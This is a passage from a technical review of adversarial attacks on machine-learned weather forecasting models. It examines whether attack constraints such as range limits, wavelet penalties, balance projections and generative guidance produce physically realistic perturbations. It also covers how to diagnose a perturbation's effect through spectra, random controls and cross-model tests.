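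$$L_\infty = 0.01\sum_{t,n}\max\big(0,\; \|Z_{t,n}\|_\infty-\epsilon_n\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{TV}} = 0.01\sum_{t,n}\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{TV}(Z_{t,n})-\tau_n\big).$$

Here $Z_{t,n}$ is the complete field of variable $n$ at step $t$ of the forecast, $\epsilon_n$ is the largest value the variable reaches in a five-day forecast, and $\tau_n$ is its average total variation over that period. The optimizer can exceed either threshold if doing so brings the forecast close enough to the target.

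The range penalty is loose because it uses one limit for the whole globe. A point in the Amazon may take any value that occurs somewhere on Earth. It may even take values that occur nowhere, because in standardized units the limit applies to the absolute departure from the mean. If the global mean temperature is 5 °C and the coldest point is at −50 °C, the limit also allows 60 °C. The published limits also do not fit their definition, since 19 of the 20 are below 0.000005, far too small to be the largest value of any of these fields. If the experiments used those numbers, the penalty acted on the most extreme value of almost every field, even when that value was realistic.

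The main constrained experiments allowed changes only to the temperature 2 metres above the ground. Such a change can be smooth and still be inconsistent with the other variables. For example, a 12 °C rise at the centre of a region could fade steadily to zero over 1,500 km. Neighbouring points on FourCastNet's quarter-degree grid would then differ in their change by only about 0.2 °C, so the total variation would barely increase.

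But the air at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, keeps its old temperature, so it is now 22 °C cooler than the air near the ground, instead of the usual 10 °C or so. The temperature therefore falls by almost 15 °C per kilometre, whereas a deep layer of dry air overturns once the rate exceeds 9.8 °C. The surface pressure is also wrong. If the warming fades to zero at 850 hPa, the air below that level is about 6 °C warmer on average and should be 29 metres thicker. With the 850-hPa height unchanged, the surface pressure should be about 3 hPa lower.

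Small changes to near-surface temperature alone can be realistic. On a calm, clear night, the coldest air may be only tens of metres deep, and an analysis could be wrong by a degree or two there but correct higher up. The changes in WAAPO were much larger. The global temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times the overall size of the Gaussian noise that Arif and colleagues use for comparison. Its root-mean-square change was about 0.76 standard deviations, or 16 °C, by the same calculation as for the South American attack.

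The attack worked without changing near-surface wind or surface pressure. They list this as a success, but it is a defect in a test of realism. Restricting an attack to a few variables makes fewer fields look altered, while also preventing the other fields from changing as they would in a real analysis error.

Arif and colleagues show the results only in maps, so it is hard to judge how much the restrictions weaken the attack. The global temperature-only attack produced much the same forecast as the unrestricted one. The South American attack changed the forecast mainly inside its region, but the temperatures there still didn't resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that spatial mixing diluted the change. This is plausible because a wind of 10 metres per second carries air about 860 km in 24 hours, which would have brought unaltered air into the region. The optimization may also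 have contributed, since restricting the variables made the gradients explode at first. The search became stable only after the researchers limited the size of the gradients and adjusted the step size during the run.

### Penalties on wavelet bands

In *FABLE*, the constraint acts on scale. The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, replaces each pair of neighbouring values by their average and their difference, apart from a scaling factor. Deng and colleagues apply it along time, latitude and longitude, which gives eight bands. They then minimize

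$$\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\sum_{b}\omega_b\,\|C_b-C'_b\|_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the distance from the target forecast, $C_b$ and $C'_b$ are the original and altered coefficients in band $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The weight $\omega_b$ is 0.8 for bands that contain differences along one dimension, 0.5 for two dimensions and 0.2 for all three. Changes that alternate in sign from point to point and from one time to the next are therefore the cheapest of these. No single value may change by more than 2.5 standard deviations. For ERA5 temperature this is about 53 °C, so the penalty does most of the work of keeping the perturbation small.

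It is unclear how Deng and colleagues treat the remaining band, which contains only averages. They write that they leave it out of the penalty, so the coarsest changes would go unpenalized. But they also attribute the attack's shorter running time to not perturbing this band at all.

They favour fine scales because of a theorem about a single series of values, split into pair averages and pair differences. The theorem assumes that the differences are no larger in total than the averages, as in most smooth series, and that each average or difference can change by at most a fixed amount. According to the theorem, when the resulting changes in autocorrelation are added up over all lags, the worst total from changing the differences is no greater than the worst total from changing the averages.

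The idea is reasonable for smooth fields. Autocorrelation measures how well a series matches shifted copies of itself. A change that alternates in sign hardly affects this match when the series is smooth, because its products with the series mostly cancel.

However, the proof is incomplete because it compares upper bounds for the two kinds of change without showing that either total can reach its bound. The eight values 1.9, 0.1, −0.1, −1.9, 1.9, 0.1, −0.1, −1.9 are a counterexample under the proof's definition of autocorrelation. They satisfy the assumption, but for small changes the worst disturbance from altering the differences is at least 17% larger than from altering the averages. This series is much more jagged than most weather fields, so the theorem's conclusion may still hold for smooth fields.

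A second theorem states that changing the differences keeps the input closer to the original than changing the averages does. It assumes that the changes to the differences are smaller in total than the changes to the averages. Since the transform preserves the size of the changes, this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion.

**What the realism score rewards.** A perturbation can preserve autocorrelation without resembling an analysis error, even if the autocorrelation theorem holds for weather. Changing a pair average by $a$ gives the perturbation $(a, a)$, and changing a pair difference gives $(a, -a)$. In the earlier two-point example, where neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance from typical errors was 19 times larger for $(a, -a)$ than for $(a, a)$. The attack therefore favours $(a, -a)$, which a covariance check would count as unlikely.

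The same conflict appears in a spectrum. The illustrative numbers below are for a field with a strong large-scale component and a weak fine-scale one, where the same amount is added to the amplitude of one or the other.

| | Large scale | Fine scale |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude in the weather | 10 | 0.1 |
| Typical amplitude of analysis error | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Amplitude of perturbation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
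| Change in the field's squared amplitude | 6.1 | 0.15 |
| Squared perturbation relative to typical error | 0.36 | 36 |

The fine-scale perturbation changes the field's variance about 40 times less than the large-scale one does, so it does better on a score based on the whole field. But its own variance is 36 times that of a typical error at the same scale, so a spectral check would flag it. The large-scale perturbation would pass the spectral check but score worse on autocorrelation.

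**Trade-off with hitting the target**

Deng and colleagues varied the penalty in an attack on CLCRN, a model they trained to forecast North American temperature. Errors are in standardized units, and lower is better.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Error at target | Average change to input | Disturbance to spatial autocorrelation | Disturbance to temporal autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.0301 | 0.1457 | 0.0495 |
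| 0.000001 | 0.39 | 0.0135 | 0.0639 | 0.0260 |
| 0.00001 | 0.46 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 2.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

A moderate penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$ made the average change 50 times smaller than without a penalty, while the error at the target rose by only about half. Much of the improvement in realism may simply reflect the smaller perturbation, because the score compares complete fields. At the strongest penalty, the attack did little better than random noise, which had a target error of 2.2 in a similar test. This suggests that the coarsest band was fixed after all, since the attack could otherwise have kept using coarse changes.

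The wavelet attack lost more accuracy on ERA5 temperature, where its error at the target was 3.05, compared with 0.63 for ALA, an attack that changes the input directly without wavelet weights. Random noise had an error of 37.6, so the wavelet attack still moved the forecast most of the way to the target. Its average change was less than half of ALA's, and it disturbed temporal autocorrelation less (0.029 against 0.074). The spatial scores were almost equal, at 0.0018 and 0.0019, and ALA had the better spatial score on the North American temperature data. The wavelet weights therefore improved temporal realism more than spatial realism.

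All these experiments used one variable at a time. For the ERA5 tests, Deng and colleagues trained a version of FourCastNet on the coarse 5.6-degree grid to predict a single variable from past maps of that variable alone. A temperature perturbation cannot be inconsistent with the wind or pressure in such a model because the model doesn't receive them. The experiments therefore don't test whether perturbations preserve balance, and Deng and colleagues leave consistency between variables to future work.

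### Localized changes to cyclone forecasts

Cyc-Attack, from Deng and colleagues, is a method for steering tropical cyclones in one-degree GraphCast forecasts. A separate program, TempestExtremes, locates cyclones in each forecast by finding low sea-level pressure with a warm core. Cyc-Attack first constructs an altered forecast with the desired track, then searches for changes to GraphCast's two input states that would produce a similar forecast.

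The search takes smaller steps farther from the original and desired tracks, and a penalty discourages changes far from both. A Gaussian filter smooths the gradient separately for each variable. No value may change by more than three standard deviations.

Deng and colleagues map the resulting perturbation for Hurricane Irene of 2011. The wind changes are relatively large and localized, while the changes to sea-level pressure and geopotential are generally smaller and smoother. This looks physically reasonable because geostrophic wind depends on the slope of the geopotential field, so realistic wind errors have more fine structure than the matching height errors. However, the smoother height changes do not show that the wind and height match, because the Gaussian filter alone could have produced the difference in smoothness. The maps also cover only one storm.

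The choice of variables makes hydrostatic balance impossible. The attack changes geopotential and temperature at 300 and 500 hPa but, according to the published list, leaves both unchanged at 400 and 600 hPa. Like the ripple in the first example, a change in the height of the 500-hPa surface requires opposite temperature changes in the layers above and below it. But only the 500-hPa temperature can change, so the average temperatures of the two layers must instead move in the same direction.

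Deng and colleagues assess physical realism by comparing the range of values in the altered inputs with the range in data for 285 tropical cyclones. The table gives geopotential converted to height.

| Variable | Range in the 285 cyclones | Range in the altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Eastward or westward wind at 10 m | 0–36.4 m/s | 0–31.5 m/s |
| Northward or southward wind at 10 m | 0–36.7 m/s | 0–27.0 m/s |
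| Sea-level pressure | 913–1,068 hPa | 932–1,051 hPa |
| Height of the 500-hPa surface | 4,415–6,025 m | 4,463–6,457 m |
| Height of the 300-hPa surface | 7,726–9,866 m | 7,775–10,640 m |

The near-surface wind and pressure stay within ranges that combine all locations and dates, so the values are not absurd, but they may still be wrong for their place or date. For example, a sea-level pressure of 932 hPa can occur in the centre of a strong typhoon but not under a subtropical high. The table omits temperature and upper-level wind, which the attack also changes.

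The geopotential values, which Deng and colleagues describe as slightly outside the range, exceed it by about 431 metres in height at 500 hPa and 774 metres at 300 hPa. If the surface pressure stayed the same, raising the 500-hPa surface by another 431 metres would require the lower half of the atmosphere to be about 21 °C warmer. Deng and colleagues expect that a tighter limit on each value would keep the values within the range, though it could also weaken the attack.

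They also tried to detect the perturbations statistically. For each variable, they fitted principal components (common patterns) to untampered inputs, then measured how much of an attacked input those patterns failed to reproduce. With the threshold set so that 5% of untampered inputs would be flagged, the test caught 30% of the attacks. After they reweighted the variables using examples of other attacks, it caught 80%. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten storms, and neither version caught any attacks at the strictest threshold. Still, the improvement suggests that the perturbations share a recognizable structure that natural variation lacks.

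It is unclear how much the constraints weaken the attack. The constrained attack produced 65% of the desired tracks, where success meant that at least half of a track's positions were within 2° of the target. ALA produced only 4%, although its average change to the input was almost nine times larger. However, the constrained attack also used the altered forecast to guide its search, which ALA did not. For Hurricane Zeta, the attack could move the track by an average of 180 or 240 km but not by 480 or 755 km. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that larger diversions may require less physically plausible changes.

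### Penalizing or removing imbalance

To make a search respect balance, one can add the balance residuals of the perturbation to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bal}} = \mu_g\left\langle\frac{|r_g|^2}{s_g^2}\right\rangle + \mu_h\left\langle\frac{r_h^2}{s_h^2}\right\rangle .$$

Here $r_g$ and $r_h$ are the geostrophic and hydrostatic residuals of $\delta$, and $s_g$ and $s_h$ are the typical residuals of real analysis errors at the same level and latitude. The weights $\mu_g$ and $\mu_h$ set the penalty's strength. The geostrophic term should leave out the tropics. Because real errors contain some imbalance, it makes sense to penalize only the amount by which each average exceeds 1.

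A projection removes imbalance completely. It splits the perturbation into a part that satisfies the balance relations and a remainder, and discards the remainder. Take one height value and one wind value, scaled so that they are equal when in balance. An attack on height alone is $(1, 0)$, which one can write as

$$(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, -0.5).$$

The projection keeps $(0.5, 0.5)$. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu$ times the squared mismatch to a penalty of half the squared size would instead divide the second part by $1 + 2\mu$, which leaves a tenth of the imbalance when $\mu = 4.5$.

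The cost in strength is easy to calculate for small perturbations. If $\Pi$ is the projection and $g$ the gradient, the best balanced perturbation has

$$\frac{|\Pi g|}{|g|}$$

times the effect of the best unconstrained one of equal root-mean-square size. In the example this is 71%. In a fully balanced state outside the tropics, the geopotential field approximately determines temperature and both wind components, leaving one free field out of four. A gradient with no preference for balance would then keep about $\sqrt{1/4}$, or half, of its effect.

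The ratio also quantifies the test that the Canadian study suggested. An attack that keeps much less than half its strength after projection depends mainly on mismatches between variables.

Projection can introduce errors whichever field it starts from. Calculating the wind from the perturbed height field amplifies fine-scale noise, as in the balance checks. Calculating the height from the rotational wind avoids this, but it discards height changes that had no matching wind, even at the large scales where they would persist in the atmosphere.

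Enforcing the size limit can also undo the projection, because clipping each value separately reduces the largest wind changes without reducing the matching height changes. Scaling the entire perturbation by a single factor preserves the balance between wind and height.

A projection also leaves the scales of the perturbation free.

### Searching in the variables of data assimilation

Forecasting centres face a similar problem when they use observations to correct a short forecast. The correction should have realistic scales and realistic links between variables, but the background-error covariance matrix $B$ is too large to store. Variational data assimilation, which finds the correction by minimizing a cost function, gets around this by writing

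$$\delta = U\chi, \qquad B = UU^{\top}.$$

The numbers in $\chi$, called control variables, have a variance of 1 and are assumed to be uncorrelated with each other. The operator $U$ turns them into a realistic correction by spreading each one over neighbouring places and levels, scaling it to the typical size of errors and adding the changes needed for balance.

A common set of control variables is vorticity, humidity, and the parts of divergence, temperature and surface pressure that vorticity does not predict. Changing the vorticity then changes temperature and pressure to match, while the other control variables allow as much imbalance as forecast errors usually contain.

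An attack can search over $\chi$ instead of $\delta$, with a limit on the root-mean-square size of $\chi$. This is the covariance limit derived earlier, with $B$ as the covariance, so the best small perturbation is proportional to $Bg$.

A two-variable example shows how this treats imbalance. Suppose wind errors have a standard deviation of 1, and height errors equal the wind error plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then, with wind first,

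$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Forecast depends on | Gradient | Best perturbation under the covariance limit | Effect with an ordinary size limit of 1 | Effect with a covariance limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height alone | (0, 1) | (0.96, 1.04) | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Mismatch between height and wind | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.30) | 1.41 | 0.30 |

If the forecast depends only on height, the search also changes the wind, because realistic height errors come with matching winds. If the forecast responds only to a mismatch between height and wind, the attack loses almost four fifths of its effect. Some effect remains because the assumed errors are slightly unbalanced. A strict projection would remove the effect entirely.

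Applying this test to a learned model usually requires converting perturbations from a physics-based model's own vertical levels to pressure levels, which adds small imbalances. GraphCast also needs two input states. Perturbing them independently could create a false rate of change, so it would be better to perturb the earlier state and use a physics-based model to carry the change forward six hours. Any faults in $B$ also affect the test, including the tendency of $B$ to make changes to a finished analysis too smooth.

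A simpler alternative is to build the perturbation from differences between members of an assimilation ensemble. One can search for the weighted sum of these differences that changes the forecast most, much as Hamill and colleagues did. The sum keeps any linear balance that the differences share. But an ensemble of 50 covers few of the possible patterns, so if the search finds nothing harmful, that might mean only that the ensemble did not include the dangerous patterns.

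### Sampling from a generative model

A generative model can constrain the search without explicit balance equations, because it has learned from data which values occur together. Ueyama and colleagues use GenCast in this way to look for weather interventions that would reduce extreme rainfall.

GenCast refines random noise into a 12-hour forecast in 20 steps. At each step, a network estimates the change in the atmosphere, $\hat Z_i$. The method computes how this estimate would affect the average rainfall in the target area 12 hours later and adjusts it to

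$$\tilde Z_i = \hat Z_i - \lambda\,\nabla_{\hat Z_i}\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average rainfall and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the guidance. Later steps refine the adjusted estimate, which tends to remove features that GenCast considers unlikely. The method makes no adjustment at the last noise level. The perturbation is the difference between the guided state and the state that GenCast would have produced without guidance.

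In a simple case, this is equivalent to a covariance limit. Suppose GenCast's possible forecasts have a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $P$, and rainfall depends linearly on the state with gradient $g$. Ideal guidance would multiply the probability of each state $x$ by $e^{-\lambda g\cdot x}$. The result is another Gaussian with the same covariance, but with its mean moved to

$$m - \lambda P g .$$

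The shift has the same form as $Bg$, so it reflects the scales and links between variables that GenCast has learned. The actual method only approximates ideal guidance, and a large $\lambda$ can still push the state outside the range of realistic weather. Unlike $\varepsilon$ in the other attacks, $\lambda$ doesn't directly limit the size of the perturbation.

$P$ describes the uncertainty of a 12-hour GenCast forecast, which is closer to background error than to analysis error. It also includes any fine-scale noise that GenCast leaves in its winds. A generative model trained on differences between assimilation members would better represent analysis error.

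The experiments also lose some of the consistency that GenCast provides, because Ueyama and colleagues perturb only temperature and wind. They exclude humidity because evaporation would quickly replace any moisture removed over the open ocean, which makes sense for an intervention. But geopotential keeps its unguided values and no longer matches the new temperature and wind. Their method also allows keeping the complete guided state, which would test the generative constraint more fairly.

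On the 219 rainfall events, the attack by Imgrund and colleagues reduced rainfall the most and brought the most grid points below the extreme threshold. It also changed the forecast more outside the target area. Weak guidance had little effect on either, while stronger guidance removed more rain. The guided search was also faster, taking 8.4 seconds per event compared with 14.1.

Ueyama and colleagues judge a perturbation's plausibility by how it varies with height and variable, how far it moves GenCast's internal representation, and whether it also works in other learned models. They conclude that guidance gives more plausible perturbations than the attack. The internal-representation test is partly circular because the guidance uses GenCast to keep the state close to what GenCast predicts. Transfer to other models is stronger but still imperfect evidence. None of these tests measures balance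 directly.

### How the constraints compare

The entries for balance projection, control variables and generative models describe what these methods should achieve in principle.

| Constraint | Values in normal range | Smooth or correlated | Scales of analysis errors | Variables in balance | Evolves as in the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected variables and regional mask | No | No; the mask can add a sharp edge | No | No; often makes it worse | No |
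| Range limit | Only as loosely as the limit | No | No | No | No |
| Total-variation penalty | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Wavelet weights that favour fine scales | No | Preserves autocorrelation of the whole field | No; may favour the wrong scales | No | No |
| Distance weighting and gradient smoothing | No | Yes, if the smoothing is strong enough | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Balance penalty or projection | No | No | No | Yes, outside the tropics | Less of the change disperses as gravity waves |
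| Control variables | Usually, with a suitable size limit | Yes | Yes, if the covariance is right | Yes, with realistic imbalance | More likely, but needs testing |
| Generative model | Usually, if guidance is weak | Usually | Those of the model's own forecast errors | Approximately, if all variables change together | More likely, but needs testing |

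## Examining the forecast that follows

A perturbation can have realistic scales and good balance and still make a network respond in a way the atmosphere would not. The false forecast alone is weak evidence of whether the response is physical, because an attack can make a storm fade plausibly, as the attack on GenCast did with Cyclone Amphan. It is more informative to follow the perturbation from the first forecast step onwards, compare its effects with those of other perturbations, and then test it in other models.

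### Following the difference step by step

The basic procedure is to run the model from $x_0$ and from $x_0+\delta$ and subtract the two forecasts at every step:

$$d_k = F_k(x_0+\delta) - F_k(x_0), \qquad G_k(l) = \frac{S_{d_k}(l)}{S_\delta(l)} ,$$

where $F_k$ is the forecast after $k$ steps and $S$ the spectrum. $G_k(l)$ below 1 means that the difference has lost variance at that scale. Variance can also move between scales, so a large $G_k$ at $l = 10$ does not prove that the part of $\delta$ at $l = 10$ grew. Filtering $\delta$ into bands and running each band separately shows which one produced the false forecast. While the response is linear, the separate responses add up to the full one.

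The balance relations apply to $d_k$ as well as to $\delta$. In the atmosphere, most of an unbalanced change would disperse within about a day, so outside the tropics the geostrophic index $I_g$ of $d_k$ should fall during the first few steps. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather skips this period, so a version with a shorter step is better for examining it.

The difference between two forecasts also has a physical limit. When the forecasts have become unrelated at some scale, the kinetic energy of their difference is twice that of the weather at that scale, because the variances of two independent fields add. A difference that stops growing far below this level, or rises above it, is suspicious.

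With GenCast, the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts must use the same random draws, or the difference between them will include the model's own random variation. One should also run the unperturbed forecast twice, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run these networks can give slightly different results for identical inputs. The difference between these two runs is the smallest effect that the comparison can detect.

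### Random perturbations as controls

Repeating the procedure with random perturbations shows whether the optimization mattered. The simplest control keeps the spectrum of $\delta$ but draws new random harmonic coefficients for each variable and level. This preserves the size and spatial scales of $\delta$ but loses its links between variables, vertical structure and location.

Shifting the perturbation in longitude is a stricter control. The spectrum stays the same, and so do the geostrophic and hydrostatic residuals, because the Coriolis parameter depends only on latitude. The perturbation loses only its alignment with that day's weather and the surface below. If the original perturbation has a much larger effect than several shifted copies, that effect must depend on its position relative to the weather, the surface or the network's grid. For FourCastNet, shifting by an even number of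 degrees keeps the perturbation aligned with the model's 2° patches, which rules out the grid as an explanation.

If the random controls change the forecast about as much as the attack does, the forecast was already uncertain, and an ordinary analysis error as large as the attack's perturbation could have had a similar effect. But the controls will rarely produce the specific change the attacker wanted, so the comparison should include both the size of $d_k$ and the change at the target.

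### What learned models do without an attack

An attacked forecast may contain noise or imbalance that the model would have produced anyway. Only noise or imbalance in excess of that in an unattacked forecast at the same lead time is evidence that the perturbation is physically implausible.

GenCast shows how large this baseline can be. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that the kinetic energy spectrum of its 2021 forecasts at 300 hPa had a flattened tail from the first step. In ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, energy at the smallest scales declined over time. In GenCast it rose until the spectrum levelled off like that of white noise, according to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, the study's summary. Maps of the wind's sharpness showed a grainy texture where the edges of the jet stream should have been. The researchers found the flattened tail in four versions of GenCast and in ECMWF's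 AIFS-ENS.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, partly confirmed this with 50-member ensembles at 500 hPa. Over four and a half days, GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy at small scales, while ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the stochastic version of NeuralGCM lost energy there. FourCastNet 3 stayed near its starting level, apart from an artificial peak near a wavelength of 400 km. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from the noise used in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which is independent from point to point, whereas NeuralGCM and FourCastNet 3 use spatially correlated noise. All the forecasts started on the same date, 26 June 2021.

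They nevertheless found that GenCast's spectrum followed the expected slope of about $l^{-3}$, which seems to contradict the plateau. One reason may be the different pressure level. Another may be that they first converted the forecasts to a one-degree grid, since averaging 16 quarter-degree values into one removes about 94% of the variance of independent noise. Anyone looking for noise in an attacked forecast should therefore use the model's own grid.

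The two groups also explain the loss of energy in the physics-based forecasts differently. Kim's group attributes it to dissipation, and Chen's to a transfer of energy towards larger scales. A change in the spectrum cannot distinguish these explanations, since the small scales lose energy either way. It does show that GenCast's small-scale energy drifts in the wrong direction, so a rise in that energy after an attack on GenCast is evidence against the perturbation only if it exceeds the drift.

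**Hydrostatic imbalance**

Hydrostatic balance has a baseline of its own. Subramaniam and colleagues trained a small model with 8.5 million parameters, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on hydrostatic residuals. For a residual $r$ and a tolerance $\alpha$, which they set separately for each layer, the penalty was

$$f(r) = \frac{(r/\alpha)^2}{1+e^{\,1-(r/\alpha)^2}} .$$

This penalty is weaker than an ordinary squared penalty for small residuals, which also occur in ERA5, and approaches it for large ones. The strictest version based the tolerance on the median residual in ERA5.

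In 60-day forecasts, the average residual in the lowest two layers started at about 0.7 K. It fell below 0.05 K in the strictest version and to about 0.2 K in the most lenient. Across all layers, the adjustment took 3 to 10 days, compared with minutes in the atmosphere. An imbalance on day 2 of an attacked forecast may therefore be one the model has not yet removed.

However, the model's slow adjustment does not directly measure a physical process, because much of the initial residual comes from the model's widely spaced levels. The final residual in the strictest version was also smaller than that of ERA5 with all its levels, so the forecasts may have reached balance partly by becoming vertically smoother.

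An unattacked model can produce physically implausible wind, as it did in a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma. Without the penalty, the model placed a patch of strong near-surface wind well northwest of the eye, where the height field was too flat to support it. The patch coincided with a large error in virtual temperature. Fine-tuning removed the patch and kept the residual below 0.25 K throughout the region. If this forecast had followed an attack, an analyst could easily have blamed the perturbation for the patch.

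**Hurricane winds**

Larger models also have this problem. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a 2026 study by Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and colleagues, who ran Pangu-Weather and Aurora on about 200 Atlantic and Pacific storms from 2020 to 2025. Both models predicted the tracks well, but their predicted winds departed notably from gradient-wind balance, particularly near the storm centres. The predicted inner cores were also too large, especially in stronger storms.

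The core-size error depends on a storm's strength, so if an attack turns a weak storm into a strong one, its core should be compared with those of other strong storms that the same model has forecast, rather than with the unattacked forecast of the same storm. ERA5 is also an imperfect standard because it tends to underestimate peak intensity.

### Growth from very small differences

The most closely studied difference between learned and physics-based forecasts is how quickly tiny changes grow. In the atmosphere, the smallest changes are expected to grow fastest. They first amplify in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, then spread through gravity waves and outflow, and finally affect whole weather systems. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it implies that better analyses can extend useful forecasts only up to a limit.

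In 2023, Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this rapid growth (*Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*). They took differences from ECMWF's assimilation ensemble, shrank them to 0.1% of their normal size and added them to an analysis from June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. In the physics-based model ICON, with a 2.5-km grid, the energy of the differences grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours, or roughly 300-fold in amplitude. In Pangu-Weather, the differences grew only at the rate typical of ordinary forecast errors, whose energy doubles in about a day.

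Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test with six learned models. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM did show some, but it appeared as noise across the map instead of following the rain, and at small scales it stopped at least a factor of 10 below the physical ceiling.

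When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs instead of GPUs, the fast growth disappeared. In GraphCast, the same change made the differences about five times smaller. The growth evidently came from numerical errors that were larger than the tiny perturbations.

They also calculated the divergent wind's share of the early growth, which was more than half in ICON but less than half in every learned model, and between 30% and 40% in those free of noise. An 80-km version of ICON, whose winds were about as smooth as those of most of the learned models, still reproduced the main features of the butterfly effect, so low resolution does not explain the learned models' failure to do so.

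**Later tests and a disputed cause**

Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed that the growth was missing in models they trained themselves, though their ICON results came from Selz and Craig. They also ran each official version of Pangu-Weather continuously. In the 24-hour version, differences again grew slowly and at the same rate regardless of their initial size. In the one-hour version, small differences grew rapidly and the smallest grew fastest, but its forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

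The one-hour result may not be the real butterfly effect, because the early growth did not necessarily occur where it was raining and the variance at the smallest scales eventually exceeded the physical limit. The result still shows that perturbation growth can depend on the time step, even among networks from the same developers trained on the same data. Anyone testing an attack on the 24-hour version should therefore also try it on the shorter-step versions.

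Selz and Craig blame the training data. Analyses differ from the true atmosphere by far more than 0.1% of the usual uncertainty, so a network can't learn from them how such tiny differences develop. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the data, but they attribute the missing effect to the removal of small, fast processes rather than to analysis errors. Networks they trained on climate model output, which contains no analysis error, also lacked the effect.

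Their best evidence comes from a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and loss. The networks that were given only the slow variables at long intervals had no butterfly effect. Those that were given all the variables at short intervals did have one, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately. This is a clean test of the cause in that system, but in real weather models they could vary only the time step.

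**Where attacks fall on this scale**

In ICON, the growth rate was roughly constant for differences between 10% and 100% of the normal analysis uncertainty and increased below 10%. On the larger reading of its budget, the GenCast attack allows a perturbation of about 7% of background error. This is near the point where the two kinds of model begin to differ, though background error and analysis uncertainty are not quite the same. On the smaller reading, 0.25%, the perturbation would be well inside the range where they differ. It would also be in the range where numerical noise seemed to affect GenCast, an effect Selz and Craig first noticed at about 0.5%.

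Without the butterfly effect, a learned model responds too weakly to very small changes in general, but it may still be sensitive to small changes optimized to alter its forecast.

### How a model can damp noise and amplify a pattern

*Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) shows both kinds of response in the same network. Jens Winkler and Michael Denhard of the German weather service used the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather without computing gradients. They started with eight patterns of random noise, ran a forecast from each, and used the resulting differences as the next perturbations. After 12 rounds, they had 96 patterns and calculated which combinations grew most. They repeated this every day from December 2024 to February 2025 for the area north of 35° N.

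The resulting singular vectors had the scale of ordinary weather systems. Their temperature changes were concentrated near the surface and their wind changes around the jet streams. When the researchers extended the search to the whole globe for one date, the patterns appeared in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres but not in the tropics.

The singular vectors grew from the first forecast step. Random noise lost most of its amplitude in that step and needed about four days to regain it. By 48 hours, the remaining noise had formed patterns resembling the singular vectors.

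A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that one in every 256 independent patterns doubles in amplitude each day and all the others shrink to a tenth. Random noise contains equal amounts of every pattern, so its amplitude after $k$ days, relative to the start, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^k}{256} + \frac{255}{256}\times 0.01^k}\,.$$

| Day | Random noise | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|
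| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 16 |

The numbers are invented to match the four-day recovery. In the example, the same patterns keep growing, which is only roughly true because the weather changes. The example still shows that damping and amplification don't need separate mechanisms, because nearly all of the noise is in patterns that shrink, while an optimizer can put the whole perturbation into patterns that grow.

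Winkler and Denhard attribute the damping to Pangu-Weather's design, which compresses the atmospheric state into a much smaller internal representation. The compression removes most fine detail, but a particular fine-scale pattern could still pass through if the network's weights happen to add its values instead of cancelling them. A model that damps random noise at a wavelength of 300 km could therefore still respond strongly to one specific pattern at that wavelength.

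The smoothness of these singular vectors is weaker evidence than it appears, because after the first round the search combined patterns that the network had produced, and the network produces smooth fields. Pangu-Weather could respond strongly to a rough input that lies outside the 96 patterns. A gradient-based attack is not restricted to combinations of those patterns. The search also changed only temperature and wind, which left the geopotential inconsistent with both. The study did not run the patterns in a physics-based model.

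### Repeating the test in other models

The most direct way to test whether the perturbation's effect is specific to the attacked network is to run it in a second learned model and then in a physics-based one. The random controls should go through the same models.

| Where the attack has far more effect than the controls | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only in the attacked model | The attack exploits an artefact of that model |
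| In both learned models but not in the physics-based one | The learned models share an artefact, or both respond to an imbalance that the physics-based model removes |
| In the attacked and physics-based models but not in the second learned one | The sensitivity is real, and the second learned model misses it |
| In all three | The sensitivity is real, although the perturbation may still be unlikely as an analysis error |

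The results will rarely be so clear. For example, the starting states that Vonich and Hakim optimized for GraphCast also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, but by much less.

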